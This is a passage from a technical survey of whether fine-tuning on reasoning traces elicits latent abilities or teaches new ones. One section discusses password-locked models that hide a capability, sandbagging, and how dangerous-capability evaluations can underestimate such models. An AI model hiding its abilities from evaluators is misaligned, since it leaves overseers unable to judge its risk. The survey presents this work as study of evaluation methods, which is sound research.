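where $s(D)$ is its score and $D_{\max}$ is the largest number tried. If $g$ is already 0.8 at a few hundred traces, elicitation probably explains most of the gain. A curve that keeps climbing is harder to read, because the student may be learning new techniques or using old ones more reliably.

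If performance rises steeply with the first few traces, a strong student may have learned a new method from them, or the traces may have made an existing ability more reliable. Sampling the student repeatedly before it is trained on the traces can help distinguish the two. If it already solved the same test problems occasionally, the second explanation is correct.

### Twenty traces on a base model

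Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tested how much the base model Qwen2.5-32B could learn from a few traces in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They took 50 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics, sampled 512 solutions to each from QwQ-32B-Preview, and kept one correct solution per problem. They then fine-tuned the student on 10 to 50 of these traces, which averaged about 3,500 tokens each. To test the student, they had it attempt each of 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT contests 64 times.

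| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | Examples | Accuracy | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but 20 QwQ traces in the prompt | – | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| QwQ traces | 20 | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| QwQ traces | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| QwQ traces with wrong final answers | 50 | 21.2% | 33.6% |
| QwQ traces for only ten problems, five each | 50 | 21.2% | 33.2% |
| Solutions from an instruction-tuned model | 4,953 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
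| The same solutions with self-checks added | 4,953 | 12.4% | 15.8% |
| Human solutions, first version | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| *Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, for comparison* | – | 11.7% | 16.1% |

With 20 traces, the student beat a mathematics model more than twice its size by 5.4 points in accuracy and 11.6 in majority voting. The group didn't report how the untrained student did on the bare questions, so we can't calculate exactly how much training helped. The closest comparison is the first row, where the prompt included the 20 traces. That prompt would have been about 70,000 tokens long, which may have hurt the model's answers.

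The ten-problem result is the best evidence for elicitation. Ten problems can illustrate only a few techniques, yet training on five solutions to each worked as well as training on one solution to each of 50 problems. If the student had mainly been learning mathematics from the traces, the 50 problems should have helped more.

The group tried to get the same effect from other sources. They prompted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to think aloud, doubt itself and try different approaches, with the 20 QwQ traces as examples. Then they had it edit its solutions to add checks and, in one version, to make and correct a mistake. None of the students trained on these solutions did noticeably better than the 72-billion-parameter model, even with nearly 5,000 examples.

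The human solutions came from volunteers with experience in mathematics contests, who recorded their thinking in much more detail than a textbook would. The group revised the solutions three times, first adding marked stages such as "But wait...", then adding simple special cases, and finally reordering the steps to match how someone might discover them. Accuracy stayed between 3.9% and 5.5%. Having a language model edit the last version raised accuracy to 10.0% at best.

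Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' different writing styles made the solutions hard to learn from. Length alone doesn't explain the failure, since QwQ traces averaging 2,400 tokens still gave 19.7%, and the human solutions were longer, at about 3,000 tokens on average. QwQ's writing may also have been easier for the student to absorb because Alibaba built both models. Measuring the student's perplexity on each set of solutions would help test this.

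These failures complicate the case for elicitation, because the human solutions should have worked if any demonstration of careful reasoning could bring out the ability. A flat curve or any other failed distillation run may also just reflect the choice of traces.

### From a thousand traces to 800,000

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct, which the group accepted because they wanted to teach a process of reasoning.

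Some of the fine-tuned student's remaining ability could be elicited without further training. Using a program to block the marker that ends the reasoning and add the word "Wait" raised its AIME score to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. Majority voting over as many as 64 answers from the original student still scored lower than the fine-tuned one. So the traces probably did more than make the student give its most common answer more consistently.

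The 1,000 questions came from a pool of 59,000. To choose most of them, the researchers first removed questions that either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or the student had solved. They then sampled across 50 subject areas and favoured questions with long traces. Training on the whole pool gave no substantial improvement over training on the selected 1,000, which seems to show that adding more traces had stopped helping much.

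But students trained on 1,000 traces chosen at random, or only for length or variety, scored around 30% lower on AIME 2024 on average. A curve drawn with random subsets would therefore have kept rising between 1,000 and 59,000 traces. The selected set shows how few traces can be enough, but it doesn't belong on the same curve as the full pool. The selection also makes the result weaker evidence that the student already knew the mathematics, since it had just failed most of the selected questions.

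We can draw a rough curve of score against the number of R1 traces by combining results from several groups. For example, Hu and colleagues trained a student on 920 traces, and Muennighoff and colleagues list the score for Bespoke-32B, an openly available model trained on 17,000.

| R1 samples | AIME 2024 accuracy of the 32B model | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 0 |
| 920 | 61.2% | 80% |
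| 17,000 | 63.3% | 83% |
| 800,000 | 72.6% | 100% |

The models differ in their training questions and test settings, and the last step adds only about three problems on a 30-problem exam. Still, 80% of the gain came with the first 0.1% of the samples, which suggests that a Qwen2.5 model of this size already had much of what it needed for the AIME. The other 800,000 or so samples may have taught it techniques that the harder problems require, or only made it more reliable.

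### Does pre-training set the ceiling?

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 examples and got a good chat assistant. They proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. The few-trace experiments suggest that something similar may hold for reasoning. Yang, one of the lead researchers on *s1*, wrote a doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), that follows a section on sample-efficient reasoning with a discussion of pre-training as "the foundation of capability".

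The 1,000-trace result shows how far a student can get with little data. It doesn't establish the strong form of the claim, that pre-training sets a ceiling later training can't raise, because that would take evidence that much more data wouldn't improve the student further. In the rough R1 curve, the student trained on 800,000 samples did better than those trained on fewer.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue against the claim directly. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. They used base models because instruction-tuned ones had probably already trained extensively on such tasks. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

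$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. The law can't hold indefinitely because scores can't exceed 100%, but within the tested range, scores didn't jump suddenly and then level off.

The group also used GPT-4o to sort the mistakes of Llama-3 models on GSM8K. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full 7,500. In a separate comparison, Llama-3-8B scored 46.5% after 1,000 GSM8K examples but only 14.7% after the 1,000 chat examples from Zhou's experiment, so learning to answer in the style of an assistant was not enough.

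These results are good evidence that fine-tuning on more than 100 examples can improve a model further. They are weaker evidence that the model learned new abilities from the later examples, since a model that could already do each step would also make fewer mistakes if it only became more reliable. The examples were also short worked answers, which might elicit less than a reasoning model's long traces do. Raghavendra and colleagues note that total mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors (an $r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93 for Llama-3-8B in mathematics), but each correlation is based on only four versions of the model, too few for that difference to mean much.

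### Measuring the length of the shortest program

Part of this dispute comes from vague terms. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to replace "superficial" with a number of bits. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use the pre-trained model for free:

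$$C(T_\delta\,|\,\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the required score, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program with access to them. If a short program is enough, the model needed little additional information to do the task. The reduction in length that comes from having the model measures how much the model already contains about the task:

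$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\,|\,\theta)$$

No one can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers build programs and use their lengths as upper bounds on the shortest length. Some contain a prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them when they run, and others contain the weights of a small adapter. Standard software libraries don't count towards the length.

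The programs compress their text using the model's predictions, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits. At a perplexity of 1.4, a token takes about half a bit. If that were the student's perplexity on QwQ's writing, Du's 20 traces would take about 34,000 bits, or roughly four kilobytes. At the same perplexity, 800,000 traces of the same average length would take about 170 megabytes.

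A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the length of a short paragraph) was enough to bring OLMo3-32B, an openly documented base model, to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, none of the three base models had scored above 29.6%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised OLMo3-32B to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. OLMo3-7B needed about five million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. A randomly initialised network of the same design never scored above 1.1%.

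The measure also lets Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra's objection. Continued improvement with more data doesn't refute their version of the hypothesis, because adaptation can take little information to reach a good score and much more to reach the best possible one. They report the whole curve of score against length in bits, without setting a cutoff below which adaptation counts as superficial.

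The upper bounds can be very loose. For the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the GSM8K score levelled off only at 50 billion bits, about what it takes to store all the model's weights. A program could instead store the training set, which takes about 30 million bits, and repeat the fine-tuning, so the true figure is probably far lower. A short program proves that the model needs little additional information, but when the shortest known program is long, a shorter one may still exist.

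A short program can also contain something new to the model. Fermat's little theorem takes a few dozen bytes to write down, and a model that didn't know it might solve a whole class of problems after reading it. But a few kilobytes can't contain the varied mathematics needed for hundreds of unrelated contest problems. The published estimates cover grade-school mathematics rather than contest problems, and part of the improvement from a short prompt there may come from learning the answer format, so we can't use them to determine how many bits a model needs for the AIME.

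### What the student had learned before

The *s1* student was already instruction-tuned, and Alibaba had probably given it worked solutions and other mathematical training after pre-training, so its rapid improvement isn't clear evidence of what pre-training alone provides. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared the pre-trained and fully trained versions of OLMo3-7B and SmolLM3. They found that the fully trained versions reached strong scores with much shorter programs and hardly improved with programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Both models had seen the GSM8K training problems during post-training, which may explain part of the difference.

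This objection is much weaker against Du's experiment and Hu's experiment with 920 traces, because both started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. A test meant to diagnose a failed reinforcement learning run should use the exact model from that run, because a few traces might elicit abilities from an instruction-tuned version that they couldn't elicit from its base.

Even a base model may have already learned from reasoning traces, because developers now add model-written solutions to pre-training data and long traces from reasoning models have spread across the web. Pre-training on such text is a kind of distillation. If 20 more traces then produce a large gain, the ability was already present, but it may have come from an earlier teacher model.

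Qwen2.5 came out before R1, so its pre-training data can't have included R1's traces, though it could have included step-by-step solutions from earlier models and human discussions in which people try an approach and abandon it. A cleaner test would repeat the 20-trace experiment on models whose pre-training data are public, such as OLMo3, and compare versions trained with and without model-generated solutions. The source of the ability matters less for deciding why reinforcement learning failed, because the base model has the ability either way.

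### When small students fail

Training on only a few traces has so far helped mainly large students. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 traces from R1 were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. At 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the same method improved reasoning only slightly or made it worse, even though those students got better at predicting held-out text.

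One possible explanation is that the larger student simply had more parameters to train. To test this, the researchers trained it with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, in which the correction to each weight matrix $W$ is the product of two trainable vectors:

$$W'=W+uv^{\top}$$

For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the adapter trains 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. In the 32-billion-parameter student, it trained roughly ten million parameters, 0.03% as many as full fine-tuning, and the student still improved substantially. Full fine-tuning of the smallest student trains about 150 times as many parameters as the adapter, so the number of trainable parameters can't explain why only the large student improved.

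The researchers take the contrast as a sign that general reasoning ability may already be partly latent in larger models. The adapter result is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that the large student learned nothing new. The 29 traces would contain about 250,000 tokens if they were as long as R1's typical reasoning on contest problems, so even the small adapter would have had about 40 parameters per token. The number of traces therefore limited what the student could learn much more than the size of the adapter did.

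Du and colleagues also tried their traces on smaller students. The 7-billion-parameter model scored below the 72-billion-parameter comparison model, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly above it. They concluded that neither student had effectively entered a "reasoning mode", which they define as clearly outperforming a much larger model that doesn't use long traces. This test is harder for a smaller student, which could improve a lot on its own starting score and still fail.

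The training settings may have contributed too. The group chose the learning rate by testing the 32-billion-parameter student, then used the same rate for the others. For that student, a rate ten times higher cut accuracy from 19.3% to 6.5%, and a rate ten times lower cut it to 8.5%. If the best rate differs by size, the smaller students may have been at a considerable disadvantage.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, extended the curve for smaller students. They note that the well-known successes with about 1,000 examples, *s1* and LIMO, mostly involve models with around 32 billion parameters. They trained nine instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 220,000 R1 traces, and averaged the scores on AIME 2024, AMC23 and MATH500.

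With 8,000 traces, most students got worse. Even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%, and Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original score. Many of the students recovered with more traces. With 32,000, Qwen2.5-14B reached 66% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than it had before training. An experimenter who stopped at 8,000 traces would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

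Luo and colleagues attribute the initial fall to students copying the style of long reasoning before they can use it well. After training on 8,000 traces, the share of Qwen answers that reconsidered an earlier step rose from under 5% to about 75%. Longer answers give a model more chances to make mistakes. If a model makes an uncorrected error in 1% of its steps, it will complete 20 steps without such an error 82% of the time, but 120 steps only 30% of the time.

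The group checked this with artificial arithmetic problems that needed 5 to 15 simple operations. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30% and its average answer grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens. The model could already do much of this arithmetic before training, so a lack of capacity can't explain the decline. The model recovered as the number of traces grew.

The training settings may also have contributed to the low scores at 8,000 traces. All the students received about 3,000 to 4,000 updates, but each update used 8 traces in the smallest runs and 128 in the largest. Averaging over 8 traces instead of 128 makes the updates about four times as noisy. The learning rate was also five times that in Du's experiment, where 50 updates had been enough and 200 made the student worse. Some of the recovery in the larger runs may therefore have come from steadier training,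 although Luo's group chose the settings in a preliminary search.

Two of the smallest students did not recover even with 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%. These results are the strongest evidence for a capacity limit, because more data helped the other students but was not enough for these two. However, all the traces came from R1, and very small students often learn better from shorter traces or a weaker teacher.

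Luo and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning with GRPO on Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, starting from copies distilled on no traces, 8,000 traces or 128,000 traces. After this training, the copies distilled on 8,000 traces scored lower than the undistilled ones, while those distilled on 128,000 scored much higher than the undistilled ones. Fine-tuning on 128,000 traces had left the 0.5-billion-parameter student below its original score. During reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose by more than 60% and it overtook the copy that had skipped distillation, so it had learned something useful from the traces that its score after fine-tuning didn't reflect.

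## Checking the test on models whose abilities are known

Researchers can't measure how often the distillation test is wrong on ordinary models, because they don't know the right answers. If a model fails, the cause may be the network or the traces. If it succeeds, the traces may have taught it a new ability or elicited one it already had. Researchers have therefore built models whose abilities they know in advance. Some took a model with a known ability and hid that ability, while others trained small models from scratch on artificial problems so that they knew everything the models had seen.

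### Models with a hidden ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker one. For problems $x$, the training data were

$$D_{\text{lock}}=\{(x,\ \pi^{\text{weak}}(x))\}\cup\{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\ \pi^{\text{strong}}(x))\}$$

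where $\pi^{\text{weak}}(x)$ and $\pi^{\text{strong}}(x)$ are answers from the weak and the strong model. In mathematics, for example, a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which has one billion, whenever the password was missing. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. The locked model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

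A few good demonstrations were usually enough to restore the hidden performance. For programming and MATH problems, GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, so these runs were a form of distillation. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because one letter contains much less information than a worked solution. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, so the model probably wasn't learning the mathematics from them.

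Models trained on Llama-7B's weaker demonstrations did better than Llama-7B but never reached the score they got with the password, however many demonstrations they trained on. An experimenter who didn't know about the password could easily have mistaken that plateau for the network's limit.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In one method, the researchers sampled 640 answers, fine-tuned the model on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability to write and criticise programs. It worked less well on MATH, because a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely solves its problems. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens instead, reinforcement learning failed because the model gave no good answers to reinforce.

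On MATH, the network had the ability, but reinforcement learning had trouble recovering it, while training on a few demonstrations worked. An experimenter would correctly diagnose an exploration failure from these results. However, the reinforcement learning methods were simpler than GRPO, and the researchers couldn't get PPO, a more standard algorithm, to work well.

### What this means for capability evaluations

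AI developers test models for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release them. An evaluator who only prompted the locked DeepSeek model would have placed it at about the level of Pythia-1B, and one who added only reinforcement learning would still have underestimated its mathematical ability. Poor results from these methods are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if the model almost never succeeds at the start of training.

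Fine-tuning on demonstrations is a stronger check, but it needs good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Their results with Llama-7B suggest that such a test could underestimate the newer model. Evaluators of a small model can use a larger one as the teacher, but the most capable model available has no stronger teacher. Human demonstrations may not be good enough either if that model is better than people at the task.

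Evaluators also need to decide whether an ability that takes extensive training to produce should count. Greenblatt's group say that a model possesses a capability if a reasonable prompt, one that doesn't supply the capability itself, brings it out. By this definition, a base model that needs 800,000 traces to learn competition mathematics may not possess that capability. That may be the right standard for a model people can only prompt, but if they can also download and fine-tune it, evaluators need to consider what it could learn.

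### Why a planted ability may be easier to recover

For most tasks, Greenblatt's group first fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model to do the task especially well, then trained the locked model to imitate that copy's answers when the password was present. This training may have made the ability easier to bring back than one a base model picked up incidentally. The weak model had also learned to imitate the strong model's answers, so reinforcement learning had at least some successes to reinforce.

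A password lock may be a simple mechanism. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) studied eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Setting one coordinate of a model's internal activity to a value taken from an honest reference recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap, about as much as fine-tuning did. Accuracy stayed low until the coordinate crossed a threshold and then recovered, so the lock works much like a switch. We have no reason to expect that a single switch causes a base model to fail AIME problems.

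Greenblatt's group tested a less superficial lock by training 18-million-parameter models from scratch to hide an ability. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the ability first and then the lock. It still took only a small number of demonstrations, but the models only had to apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely used way to elicit hidden abilities. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that recovering an ability easily may only show that it was poorly hidden. Its researchers trained models to resist first prompting and then further training. When an ability is harder to recover, the experimenter must also confirm that it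 is still there, because a failed attempt could mean that training the model to hide the ability had destroyed it.

### How much information elicitation takes

A single demonstration can restore an ability because it only has to identify which of the model's existing behaviours the experimenter wants. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much useful information a model absorbs during training:

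$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it first trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples, both in bits.

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and the loss of each falls from 5 bits per example to 1. If one model reaches 1 bit after the first example, its excess description length is 4 bits. If the other improves steadily over all 100 examples, its excess description length is about 200 bits. The two models could have identical scores before and after training, but the first result looks like elicitation and the second more like teaching.

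Teaching takes longer partly because the examples have to cover everything the model lacks. If a task involves 100 separate facts and each example contains one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average for the model to see them all. Donoway and colleagues expect each additional example to become more useful as the model approaches full coverage, and less useful after that.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. Its controlled experiments link the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, limits the number of trainable parameters instead. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between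 a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes, which can store very little new mathematics.

Learning the answer format can produce the same pattern, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the answer tokens. That works for a short answer after a question, but reasoning traces consist mostly of reasoning, and a rapid fall in loss may only mean that the student has learned the style of the reasoning.

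### Artificial problems with known training data

Locked models have the hidden ability from the start, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning can produce solutions that a model practically never samples. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) tested this with a small model trained from scratch on a letter-rewriting game. The rules allow certain strings to contract to one letter. For example, if "nd" contracts to "q", "iq" to "s" and "qs" to "a", then "ndiq" reduces to "a" in three steps. In pre-training, the model saw only single steps, both contractions and their reverse. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a longer string to the letter the researchers had built it from, and it earned a reward if it ended on that letter.

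The model had 256 tokens for each solution. At level 1, a step-by-step solution fits. At higher levels it doesn't, so the model needs shortcuts, such as replacing "nds" directly with "a". The researchers gave the pre-trained model 16 problems at each level and recorded the share it solved at least once:

| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
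| 64 | 50.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros at levels 4 and 5 come from 32,768 failed attempts, so the average success rate on those problems was probably below one in 10,000. After training with GRPO on levels 1 to 3, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

This is direct evidence against the premise that reinforcement learning can't teach a model solutions that its base model doesn't sample. The model still learned nothing from GRPO groups in which every attempt failed. But it earned rewards on easier problems, and the shortcuts it learned there also worked on harder ones. So a model that has had no successes on a problem may still learn to solve it if training includes related problems that it can sometimes solve.

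The shortcuts appeared gradually. Training first made single steps more reliable. Contractions that combined several successive steps began to increase after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single steps by about 12,500. The model kept learning new shortcuts while using the old ones more often.

Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts worked faster at first but then levelled off, and GRPO overtook it. Both methods produced shortcuts, but many of those from fine-tuning broke the rules. The reward didn't check the intermediate steps, so an attempt with an invalid step could still succeed, and fine-tuning then copied the whole attempt. GRPO also learns from failures. If $n$ attempts in a group of $G$ succeed, and a particular rewrite appears in $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures, its effect on that rewrite is roughly proportional to

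$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

In a group of four samples with two successes, a rewrite that appears in one success and both failures gets a total advantage of $2(0.5-1)=-1$, so GRPO makes it less likely. Fine-tuning on the successes would still train the model to use it. Distillation has a similar weakness, since the student also copies the teacher's mistakes in a correct trace.

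The model needed to practice doing several contractions in a row during pre-training. In one control, Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the total number of contractions about the same but made them less likely to follow one another, and the model developed far fewer shortcuts. A base model that can do every individual step may still be poorly prepared for reinforcement learning.

The token limit makes the result less general than it seems, because the pre-trained model might have solved some of the hardest problems step by step if it could have written longer answers. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can combine familiar steps into a shorter method, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can teach the model a step it doesn't know.

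The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, which they first fine-tuned to simplify logic circuits one step at a time. They then gave it 160 problems whose step-by-step solutions wouldn't fit in 128 tokens. The fine-tuned model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts at each, but after GRPO it solved 57 within 16 attempts. Every step in these solutions was valid. The model also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required, on seven of the nine circuits where it applied. It never used another, structurally different shortcut that would have worked on 11 circuits, so the transfer was narrow.

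### What the model needs before reinforcement learning

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied the difficulty of the training problems more systematically. They pre-trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then ran GRPO on easier or harder problems. They counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning steps were also correct, which practically rules out lucky guesses.

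On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised accuracy but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. These gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard. The researchers suggest that this explains the dispute over RLVR, since Yue's group tested it mainly on kinds of problem that pre-training had already covered well.

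A further experiment used problems with the same arithmetic but a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the new setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, reinforcement learning didn't carry the model's skills over to it. At 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations, although the pre-training examples in that setting had only two. The pre-training data had 10 billion tokens, so 1% is about 100 million, far more than many specialised subjects are likely to get in a model of this size. At 0.1% or less, the model lacked something that more attempts didn't provide, so if distillation succeeded there, it would probably be teaching the model something it lacked.

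The group also tried *mid-training*, additional supervised training on correct solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations. This resembles distillation, except that a program wrote the solutions. With the same total computing budget, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The hardest problems benefited most when most of the budget went to reinforcement learning, while the 11-to-14-operation problems benefited more from mid-training. Training on correct solutions to moderately hard problems therefore seems to give reinforcement learning a better starting point for harder ones.

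### Learning to backtrack from a teacher's traces

These synthetic experiments don't test distillation from one model to another. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves a result about such distillation for a simple maze. A path leads to a fork with $W$ branches, only one of which ends at the target. Each branch contains $K$ pairs of points, and $L$ parallel paths connect the two points in each pair. The model chooses each move based only on its previous move. Before further training, it chooses at random among the available moves.

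If the model trains only on shortest paths to the target, it learns to keep going forward but gets no examples of leaving a dead end. With $L=5$, it retreats past one pair with probability $\tfrac{5}{6}\times\tfrac{1}{6}$, or about 14%, and any turn forward takes it back to the dead end. If the branch has 15 pairs, the chance of getting out without turning forward again is about one in seven trillion. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for long paths, teaches the model to retreat directly.

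Wei and Kim calculate that, after reinforcement learning, the model needs an average of 900 moves to search a maze with 15 such branches. This average grows in proportion to $WK$, whereas after training on shortest paths the search time grows exponentially with $K$. (They give the growth as $WL^K$, but their recurrence multiplies the time by $(L+1)^2/L$ for each pair, which is 7.2 for $L=5$.) In the same maze, the untrained model needs at most about 52,000 moves on average, according to a standard bound on random walks. Training on shortest paths therefore made the model much worse than it was before training, much as fine-tuning on human solutions lowered the contest scores of Qu's model.

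Wei and Kim then prove that fine-tuning the untrained model on traces from the RL-trained one brings the search time back to the order of $WK$. The traces include wrong branches and the steps back out of them. Fine-tuning makes the student's probability for each move match the teacher's at every point the traces reach, so the student learns to back out of wrong branches as directly as the teacher does.

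The proof assumes that the untrained model already represents the maze exactly, that the teacher is fully trained, and that there are enough traces to show the teacher's behaviour accurately. The student also has the same form as the teacher, so the theorem doesn't apply to a student too small to represent the teacher's method. The untrained model already makes every necessary backward move sometimes, so it would eventually reach the target by wandering, and reinforcement learning would have some successes to reward. The theorem supports the premise that traces can pass on a way of searching, but it doesn't show that they can teach a step the student would never take.

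An external program can also make up for much of what the shortest-path student lacks. If the program stops the student from making the same move twice, the student's search time falls from exponential in $K$ to the order of $WKL$, without further training.
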